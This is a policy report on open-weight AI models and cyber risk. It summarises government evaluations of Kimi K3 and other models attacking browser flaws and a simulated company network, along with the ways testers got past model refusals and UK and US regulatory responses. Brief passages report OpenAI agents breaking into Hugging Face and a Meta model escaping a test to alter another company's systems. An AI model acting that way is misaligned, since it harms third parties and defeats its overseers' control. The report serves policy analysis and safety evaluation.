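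Moonshot removed the security material from both places for its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept the ordinary programming material. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with the software's normal protections switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

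A version trained without the filtering succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the filtered version on 81.0 percent. Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it had only a small effect on what an attacker could do, because the filtered model still solved four tasks in five. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the filtered model outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4.

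Moonshot measured how much capability was missing, while AISI and its partners studied how well a filtered model resists attempts to restore what is missing. Moonshot's figures therefore don't show how quickly an attacker could recover the other 9.5 points.

The effect was probably so modest for two reasons. First, Moonshot intervened partway through training, when the model had already been trained on a lot of text about computers, whereas AISI and its partners filtered from the start. Second, hacking is hard to filter out because, as Casper and colleagues pointed out, it overlaps with programming. A developer that wants a good programming model has to keep much of the knowledge that hacking requires. Filtering should work better for subjects that few users need, such as making toxins, because a model can be an excellent programmer, translator or tutor with almost no knowledge of them.

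Moonshot defended the release on grounds of marginal risk. It said that it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Whenever a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking, this rule allows a better open model too. It sets no level of danger at which open releases should stop.

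### How well Kimi K3 could attack a network

The best government evidence on capability concerns the earlier model, Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. CAISI and AISI then tested it jointly and published their results on July 23, in principle early enough for a developer to change its plans. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests CAISI and AISI could run.

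In the first test, the model had to develop attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. On this benchmark, which Carnegie Mellon University built, a model gets some credit for making the program crash, more for reading or altering memory it shouldn't be able to reach, and the most for running arbitrary code, which amounts to taking control of the target.

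The second test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model had to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines the agencies' results with the more exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on browser flaws | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
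| Flaws that led to full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's 32.2 percent reflects partial progress on many of the flaws. It never took full control, so the score does not mean that it could exploit a third of them. A human expert might turn some of that partial progress into a working attack, but the test did not measure this.

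Kimi K3's average score on the network test understates the risk, because the model completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models did so in six or seven attempts out of ten, so Kimi K3 is much less reliable, but an attacker can try again. AISI estimated that a full-length run of GLM-5.2 cost about $46. If Kimi K3 cost the same, ten attempts would cost about $460. CAISI and AISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gets it inside the network and tells it to attack.

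Real networks can be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no human defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the goal. The model also faced no consequences for actions that should have raised an alarm. A competent security team might have noticed the intruder long before step 32, but smaller organisations often don't have one.

The agencies also reported that Kimi K3 tried to develop attacks and break into the network even though its safeguards had not been removed. AISI had found much the same with other open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past these refusals without altering the model. So for cyberattacks, at least with these models, safeguard removal may not be the main concern. A rule requiring developers to make refusals harder to remove would not help with a model that doesn't refuse.

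The testers switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best. That is the right way to compare capability, but most criminals face a different choice. They can use Kimi K3 as it is, or use a stronger closed model and risk having the request blocked, the developer alerted and their account closed. The weaker model could easily be more useful to them. To compare these options fairly, testers would also have to run the closed models with their safeguards on and let an attacker try to get round them.

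The Decoder suggests that those safeguards may also have limited what Kimi K3 learned about hacking during training. A US official had accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, a model trained on such answers would learn a lot about programming but little about attacks. That would explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general benchmarks than on these tests. This is speculation, but if it is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

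### The gap between open and closed models

Officials who want to use closed models as an early warning, as NTIA proposed, need to know how far open models lag behind them. AISI estimates this lag by finding a closed model that scored about as well as an open one and counting the months between their releases.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for novices to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

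AISI couldn't determine why the gap was longer on the network. GLM-5.2 may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may lose track of a long plan. The difference matters for forecasting because developers are working hard to make models better at long tasks for commercial reasons, and any model that gets better at planning office work may also get better at planning an intrusion.

This measure uses the date of the closed model that an open one has caught up with, so it doesn't show how long the next step will take, a limitation AISI warned about. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had recorded, and GLM-5.2 had only reached the level of the models before them. The gap could widen again if open developers find that jump hard to repeat. AISI also thought its tests slightly underestimated open models, because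 it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

DeepSeek V4-Pro is also much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek. Vals, a company that tests AI models, found a similar pattern on two simulated corporate networks, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. DeepSeek completed 73 percent of the tasks on average, against 81 percent for Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, while one with GPT-6-Sol, another OpenAI model, cost $17 to $46. Someone who can make ten or more attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with a better model may not need the better model.

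The 8-point gap Vals found looks much smaller than the one CAISI and AISI found for Kimi K3, but the companies' models and the tests were different. Easier tests also tend to show smaller differences, because two models that can do most of the tasks will both score well even if one is much better at hard tasks.

In December 2026 AISI reported tests on a much harder network, called Zero Energy, which had modern protections and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, both closed models, took control of the target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better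 starting position than AISI had intended.

That comparison included no open-weight models. But if the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear in the first half of 2027, and its developer would have no way to keep its safeguards in place. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments now. That is sensible whatever happens to open weights, because patches and alert security staff protect against attacks using open or closed models.

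### Whether a capable model helps a person

In AISI's network tests, the model carried out the attack itself, but someone making a biological weapon would have to do much of the work by hand. A model that passes a written biology test might therefore still be of little use to them. Finding out whether it helps requires observing people as they attempt such hands-on work with it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks.

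The trial is the strongest evidence against assuming that a model with the relevant knowledge and no refusals is enough to make a novice dangerous. It measured the practical help people got, which the refusal scores and network tests cannot do. Handling samples takes practice, and a beginner may not know which mistake to ask about.

But a result that is not significant doesn't rule out a real effect. Suppose the two groups were the same size, about 76 people each, and half the people in each would finish a given task without help from AI. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would then be roughly 16 percentage points either way. A trial of this size could miss an improvement from, say, 50 to 60 percent, which would matter a good deal if many people were trying to make a weapon.

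The models have also improved a lot since mid-2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones. It does not apply to everyone, either. A person with some laboratory training might get more out of the same answers because they would know how to follow them, or less because they already knew the information.

The trial was not designed to isolate the effect of removing safeguards. An experiment to measure that effect would need at least three groups doing the same tasks: people with only a search engine, people with a standard model, and people with an altered copy of that model. The difference between the two model groups would be the effect of removing the safeguards, and the difference between the search engine group and the altered model group would show how much an altered model adds to ordinary research. That is close to the measurement NTIA lacked for its analysis of marginal risk. The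 experiment would be expensive, and it would be unethical if the tasks involved real weapons, so researchers would have to use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

### Evidence of harm outside the tests

Tech Against Terrorism looked for signs that terrorists were using the models it tested and found almost none. The exception was a chatbot that a self-described Nazi had made from an altered open-weight model and was selling for $14.88, a reference to neo-Nazi number codes. According to LBC, the chatbot answered questions about explosives and toxins. Its sale does not show that any customer used it to plan an attack.

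The group's separate incident tracker seems to point the other way, but it is not evidence that altered open-weight models are responsible for attacks. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, with links to more than 70 deaths. These cases involve at least 11 different AI tools, and the tracker covers AI in general. A link to a death also does not show that the attacker needed the help, since people planned attacks long before chatbots existed.

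The cases suggest that attackers have mostly used whatever was convenient. That could change as closed models get better at refusing. CBS News reported that Tech Against Terrorism is concerned terrorists would then turn to altered models for answers they couldn't get elsewhere.

The lack of known cases is only partly reassuring, because someone who runs an altered model on a laptop may leave no record anywhere else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises the benefits of open weights, especially for people with few resources, but concludes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when users can remove the safeguards and use the models unmonitored. Police may learn that an attacker used such a model only if they seize the computer and know what to look for.

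## What did the UK Parliament find in 2026?

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, concluded that the country has too few safeguards for AI models that nobody can recall after release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, lists this among ten gaps in Britain's protections, which the committee wants a new law and a new regulator to close. Open weights were a small part of the inquiry, which covered advanced AI in general. The committee's remedies would probably work against a developer in Britain, but most leading open-weight models come from the United States and China.

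### The Lords inquiry of 2024

Parliament had already looked at open models in February 2024, when the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published a report on large language models with a chapter called "Open or closed?". The report took neither side. One of its ten core recommendations, as summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, was to treat the arguments about open and closed models with care. Open models widen access and competition but could spread dangerous capabilities beyond anyone's control, while closed models are easier to control but concentrate power in a few companies.

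The Lords were especially worried about that concentration. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), they saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A strict rule on open weights could favour large companies that sell closed models, since it would remove some of their cheapest competition.

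The Lords considered fears of human extinction exaggerated and wanted ministers to deal with more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material. But they did not rule out a catastrophe, and they noted that dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and uncontrollably without early warning. They called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, but Britain still had no such requirement by the autumn of 2026.

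### Pressure on a voluntary system

In a ministerial answer from April 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said its policy for "the vast majority of AI systems" was to regulate how people use them rather than how companies build them. AISI's job was to gather evidence on the risks and suggest improvements to companies, and it had tested more than 30 models by then.

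This policy came under pressure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new AI law. It found that regulators had no power to test models before release or to stop a release that posed unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

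Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support a bill to ban AI far more capable than people, but were exploring narrower measures on national security. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said the public should have confidence in the country's safeguards, according to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*.

On September 22 the business committee published its letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. The letters contained ten questions on subjects including compulsory safety tests and AISI's access to models and training data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

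### The hearing of October 13

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's programme for the afternoon, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), shows three panels an hour apart. The first consisted of Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, whom Infobae describes as former employees turned whistleblowers. Representatives of all four companies appeared next, followed by officials.

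Former employees questioned the industry's safety culture. They described commercial pressure, as well as contracts and financial arrangements that discourage staff from raising concerns, according to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law. The committee immediately put this evidence to the companies.

The companies disagreed about whether Britain needs binding rules:

| Company | Witness | Position on binding rules |
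|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lord Booth-Smith | Rules should be mandatory, because voluntary commitments are not enough |
| OpenAI | Tom Duff Gordon | Some rules should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Did not endorse a binding framework; the priority is standards |
| Meta | Rob Sherman | Did not endorse one; Britain already has regulators for particular sectors |

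This split partly follows the companies' businesses. Anthropic sells closed models and OpenAI sells mostly closed ones, while Google and Meta have published widely used open weights. A closed developer could meet a legal duty to control a model after release relatively easily, but a developer that publishes weights could not meet it at all. Google also sells closed models, though, so business interests can't fully explain the split.

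Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's recent decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that the company takes safety seriously. "We found it didn't refuse enough," he told MPs, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, adding that the model had not progressed enough with alignment. This is a sensible reason to hold back a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model would also have to consider what the model can do once someone removes its refusals.

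### Models their makers do not host

Duff Gordon told MPs that if Britain's intelligence services or AISI warned OpenAI that a model was dangerous, the company would check the warning immediately and treat it as a matter of the highest importance, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. If OpenAI controlled the model, it could stop training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency gave it convincing evidence of danger.

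Both witnesses qualified these promises, saying that a developer's ability to switch off a model depends on who provides it to users. Duff Gordon told the committee that OpenAI does not always control its models when someone else makes them available.

That condition covers two different situations. A closed model may run on the servers of a large cloud company, which has a contract with the developer and is easy for a government to find. A warning from MI5 could then lead to calls to both the developer and the cloud company. An open-weight model, such as OpenAI's own gpt-oss, may run on the servers of people the developer has never heard of, and nobody could recall those copies after a warning.

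The officials on the last panel had even less power. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute cannot stop a company from publishing a model the institute considers dangerous. He said it does not certify or approve models, and it depends on companies to provide closed models for testing. Cat Little, the top official at the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now.

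The next day the committee turned the hearing into a long-term inquiry. In the announcement, its chair, Liam Byrne, complained of "disarray among the tech giants" and said the government had still not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The inquiry has no fixed end. The committee plans to issue separate calls for evidence on particular questions and return to those that remain unresolved.

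### Ten gaps

The committee published its first report, HC 689, on November 18, five weeks after the hearing. The committee's 11 members were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The ten gaps they identified concern AI safety as a whole, but several are especially relevant to open weights.

| Gap | What is missing | How it bears on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| I | Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk | Without a limit, nobody can say which weights are too dangerous to publish |
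| II | Legal powers to get access to models | AISI can download published weights, but needs consent to test them before release |
| III | Independent checks on safety claims | Outsiders could test whether a safeguard survives alteration |
| IV | Controls on training, internal use and containment | These apply while the developer still has the only copy |
| V | Independently scrutinised safety assessments before deployment | This is the last chance to change an open-weight model |
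| VI | Mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | A developer cannot report misuse that it cannot see |
| VII | Powers to restrict or halt a model | These work before publication, but hardly at all afterwards |
| VIII | Safeguards for irreversible release | Open weights are the clearest case |
| IX | Clear liability and ways for victims to get redress | Several people may have handled an altered model before it caused harm |
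| X | Protection for whistleblowers | Staff may know about failed tests that the company has not published |

The committee does not think any single measure will close these gaps. It suggests that five may be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It also wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

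### Gap VIII: releases that nobody can reverse

The committee is concerned about how open-weight models spread as well as what they can do. Chinese developers are producing more and more of them. The models are cheap and easy to adopt, which will probably speed up their use around the world, and they are hard to control after release. The committee therefore expects that foreign AI systems could become embedded throughout the British economy. It also heard evidence that some models cannot reliably be recalled once many people have copied them.

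The committee is also worried that thousands of British businesses could depend on the same foreign model when someone finds a dangerous flaw in it. A corrected version would help only the businesses that installed it, and some might not know which model their software contains. The tests of altered models, which mostly measure what a criminal could do with a model, don't address this concern.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Under its proposals, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access, and the regulator could delay or prohibit a release. The committee also insists that safeguards apply while companies are still developing a system, and this timing is essential for open-weight models.

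Suppose the company that makes Larch, the imaginary open-weight model from earlier, is based in Manchester, and the government has designated the model high-risk. Before release, the company gives evaluators the weights and claims that Larch will not help anyone attack a hospital's network. The evaluators remove its refusals and find that it can carry out such an attack. Because the company has the only copy, the regulator can then block publication until the company has trained a version without the skill, or allow access only through the company's own servers.

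Suppose Larch passes its assessment and the company publishes it. The committee wants a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially, followed by restrictions or suspension if nobody can adequately control the risk. Removing Larch's safeguards would be a material change, but the company may never learn that someone has done it, and the regulator's proposed power to suspend services would have little effect on privately held copies.

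So the first assessment has to allow for the changes people are likely to make to the model later. Evaluators would need to test it with its refusals removed and after training on harmful material. They would also have to judge what people might later get the model to do, a difficulty MIRI raised with NTIA. But a regulator that tested only the published version would approve models whose safeguards people can remove in a few minutes.

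A ban on "deploying" an unsafe system might not cover a company that only uploads a model's weights and leaves others to run it. Legislators would have to regulate the publication of weights itself and specify who is responsible for an altered copy. Blaming the original developer for every later change would be unfair, but excusing the developer entirely would reduce its incentive to make safeguards that last.

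### A regulator separate from AISI

Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, and AISI would provide the technical evidence for those decisions. A new regulator would enforce the resulting rules. It could require independent checks, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services.

The committee argues that the regulator should be a separate body with legal powers, working alongside AISI, which already tests models and employs people who understand them. It credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talented staff, and wants to protect both. It also wants companies and the public to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, who acts when a company breaches them, and how to challenge a decision.

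There is a good practical case for this separation. A company may show AISI an embarrassing result if the worst outcome is advice on how to fix it, but it has reason to be more careful with an organisation that could block a product worth billions. Separation also avoids a conflict of interest, because AISI would be judging partly its own work if it had to decide whether safeguards it had helped improve were good enough.

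However, separating AISI from the regulator may offer less protection than it appears to. If AISI's findings can lead the regulator to stop a release, companies will treat AISI as part of the enforcement system whatever its legal status. The regulator would also need its own experts to understand the evidence and defend its decisions in court, and it would compete for them with AISI and AI companies that pay far more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights preferred a single independent oversight body for AI, with the power to set codes of practice and impose sanctions.

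AISI's independence from the regulator matters less for weights that are already public, since AISI can test them without anyone's cooperation. The regulator's powers would matter most in the short period between training and publication, when voluntary cooperation is least dependable, especially with developers that have no relationship with AISI.

### Would the remedy reach weights published abroad?

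The committee acknowledges that most developers of the most advanced models, open and closed, have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator's influence over a release would depend mainly on what the developer has to lose in Britain. The table assumes that Parliament backs the regulator's orders with fines.

| Who publishes the weights | What the regulator could use | Likely effect |
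|---|---|---|
| A company based in Britain | Orders and fines | The company delays or changes the model |
| A foreign company with British staff and customers | Fines on its British business | It complies, or leaves Britain out of the release |
| A foreign company with no business in Britain | Very little | It publishes as planned |
| A stranger abroad who uploads an altered copy | A request to the hosting site | The site removes the page, or doesn't |

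The first two rows cover more developers than one might expect. Google DeepMind, which makes the open-weight Gemma models, is based in London, and Meta and OpenAI have offices and many customers in Britain. They might accept British tests to avoid losing that business, but a company could decide that the British market is too small to justify delaying a worldwide release.

Leaving Britain out of a model's release would do little for safety. Law-abiding British companies would probably respect the restriction, but a criminal could download the model through a foreign server or get it from someone who already had it. The copies used against British victims could also be anywhere in the world. Britain might therefore lose some of the benefits of open weights while still facing nearly all of the risk.

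A British rule could still give defenders time to prepare. Suppose six companies can build an open model with a dangerous capability, and Britain can influence four of them. If those four are several months ahead of the others, holding back their models gives British defenders several months to patch their systems. If one of the other two publishes first, holding them back achieves almost nothing. The rule's value therefore depends on which companies are ahead. In 2026, many of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, over which Britain has little influence.

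Mondaq's *House Of Lords Committee Endorses Licensing-first Approach To AI And Copyright* explains that copyright law is also hard to enforce against AI models trained abroad, because model weights may not contain copies of the works used in training. In a 2025 case between Getty Images and Stability AI, the High Court found this to be true of an image generator that Stability AI had trained abroad. The ruling is under appeal. It concerned the wording of copyright law, so Parliament could avoid the same obstacle by writing a safety law that expressly covers weights offered to people in Britain. That would give a court authority over a foreign developer, but it would not help the court collect a fine from a company with no British assets.

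Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reaches a related conclusion about American law: export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Britain has some chokepoints of its own, since it can regulate British data centres that rent out chips, British businesses that build products on foreign models, and anyone in Britain who alters a model or shares the result.

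Some of the committee's other proposals fit these people better than gap VIII does. The committee wants criminal offences that deter harmful misuse and "activities that enable it", which could cover someone in Leeds who removes a Chinese model's safeguards and sells the copy to fraudsters. Parliament would have to draft such an offence carefully, because security teams sometimes need models that refuse less. The committee also wants clearer responsibility along the supply chain, so a British company that puts an altered model into a product couldn't just blame a developer in Beijing.

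These measures would affect the use of foreign weights in Britain but would not prevent their publication. They would not affect a hacker in another country who runs an altered model on a private server. Gap VIII's remedy would therefore mainly control developers who have something to lose in Britain, and controlling the rest would require action by other governments.

### The convention and the government's response

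Alongside its report, the committee issued a call for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It asked the government to publish its aims within three months, along with its negotiating priorities, milestones and the ministers responsible. It also asked the government to assess the options for a treaty and seek cooperation on model access, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases. Cooperation on high-risk releases is the most direct answer to the problem of foreign weights, since the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the committee warned that seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

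On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a committee of Commons committee chairs, that AI was at a "tipping point" and could start to cause significant harm. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he read out a letter from AISI, which believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also said that attackers had used AI tools in a major cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Investigators had not established who was responsible, so the attack is not yet evidence about open weights.

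Burnham wants countries to agree on four aims by the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, in what he calls the Manchester Compact. Each would be harder to achieve for open weights than for closed models:

- Humans should stay in control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check how developers manage the risks.
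- AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI is due to publish proposed international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If those standards specify how to test a model after someone has removed its safeguards, they could influence foreign developers willing to follow them, even without a British law.

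American support for a compact is doubtful. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* noted that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. A compact without the United States would leave out many of the most capable closed models and several important publishers of open weights, while one without China would do little about the models that most concerned the committee.

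Burnham's statement focused on international agreement and did not commit the government to the committee's bill or a new regulator. By convention, the government's formal reply to the report is due by about January 18, 2027.

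## How did Washington examine open-weight models in 2026?

Two inquiries in Washington dealt with open-weight models in 2026. The White House set up a voluntary review of advanced AI models before release, then exempted open-weight models from it. Meanwhile, two committees of the House of Representatives investigated why American companies were building products on Chinese open-weight models. Safeguard removal came up in both inquiries but was not the main subject of either.

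### The order of June 2

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on May 21. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). On June 2 he signed a reduced version, Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a test and a review process.

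The test is a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Biden's 2023 order also covered biological and other weapons, but under Trump's order, a model that was very good at biology and poor at hacking would not qualify.

The review has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
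2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company.
3. The two sides choose "trusted partners", who get the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The order puts the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. News outlets, including Semafor, often describe the period as a wait before public release.

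The review is voluntary, and Trump stated in the order that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Companies still feel some pressure to take part. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives have said it would be risky to skip the review. They had recently watched the government force Anthropic to switch off two models.

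Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That instruction also covers criminals who use altered open-weight models. The Abundance Institute had recommended roughly this approach to NTIA in 2024, when it proposed punishing misuse without restricting the models.

### A framework the public can't read

Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies on August 4, but did not publish it. Ramkumar's sources said that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that companies and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" meant. American open-weight models were exempt, and Chinese ones were too, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The order does not distinguish between open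 and closed models, so the exemption comes from the framework.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing leaked details reported by Axios, described tests in secure environments and limits on use of the model by the developer's own staff during the 30 days.

The administration's defenders justified the secrecy by citing national security and the likelihood that the framework would keep changing. A White House spokesperson added that officials would not "broadcast" information merely because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. He seems right, because publishing the list of exempt models would not reveal the test questions,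 which may need protecting.

Semafor's columnist offered a more modest defence, arguing that there was not yet much to hide. In his view, the review was mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new capabilities, including ones it might want for its own hacking. If so, secrecy makes more sense, but the public has less reason to be reassured when a model has been reviewed.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and later sued four agencies to get it. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records included a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government cited the Act's exemptions for classified information, information protected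 by other laws, and privileged internal documents. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the framework words its exemption for open weights, or whether it attaches conditions.

### Why leave out open weights?

The White House did not respond when CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) asked about the exemption, so most explanations come from others.

The order calls for a test of what a model can do in a cyberattack, and the result would be just as true of a copy with its safeguards removed. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that a review would be "pretty toothless" if anyone could download the model afterwards and remove its safeguards. This would be a good objection if the order called for a test of how reliably a model refuses.

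The early access for trusted partners would arguably be more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. A power company, for example, would have to fix its systems before the release.

Tech Brew thought it more likely that the administration wanted more American open-weight models to compete with China's. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build them. The Straits Times reported that he also argued, at a conference in Las Vegas, that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. His argument was against compulsory rules for any model, however, and the review is voluntary.

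Lobbying may also have mattered. Nvidia and the Little Tech Association had campaigned for open models in July. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the framework was presented. The timing suggests a possible connection, but it doesn't establish what they discussed or whether the meeting changed anything.

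A better reason for the exemption is that closed models give early warning of what open-weight models will later be able to do, which NTIA's plan also relied on. If the NSA has already tested a more capable closed model, testing an open-weight one should reveal little new, at least while open-weight models trail closed ones. Foreign developers are also unlikely to give the NSA their unreleased models, whatever the framework covers, though the government can test those models after release, as it did with Kimi K3.

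### MacCarthy's objection

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes bans on open models in general but wants the government to review them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, accepts that people can sometimes remove an open model's guardrails in minutes. But he argues that people can also get around closed models' safeguards, by fine-tuning the models or training another model on their answers, and that nobody treats this as a reason to omit the safeguards.

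The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a closed model's developer keeps some control over fine-tuning, and a model trained on another's answers is usually a worse copy. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison. Most businesses that download a model don't want to remove its safeguards, and a review could improve the version they use even if criminals use a different one.

MacCarthy's example of Meta's Muse Spark is more persuasive. During a security test, version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt the newer model from testing that the older one would need just because Meta decided to publish its weights. Nobody had to remove safeguards for version 1.1 to cause trouble, so the argument that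 safeguards will be removed anyway doesn't address this danger.

MacCarthy also thinks that a review needs to be backed by a ban on selling models that fail it. Critics often reply that criminals would download a banned model anyway. He answers that governments outlaw child sexual abuse images and many other things that criminals still obtain. Most people who want a model's weights go to a site such as Hugging Face, and many run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would still do little to stop someone from running a small model on a laptop or using a data centre abroad.

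To address risks from foreign data centres and developers, MacCarthy wants cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He would make access to the American market depend on passing safety tests, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article in Just Security, proposes the same condition for all models. Either plan would need a new law because Trump's order expressly creates no power to block a release.

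### Whether the exemption still stands

As of early December 2026, the exemption apparently still stood. Mitchell reported that officials had told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that exempt models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. The administration has announced no such change, but because the framework is secret, it could have changed the terms without announcing it.

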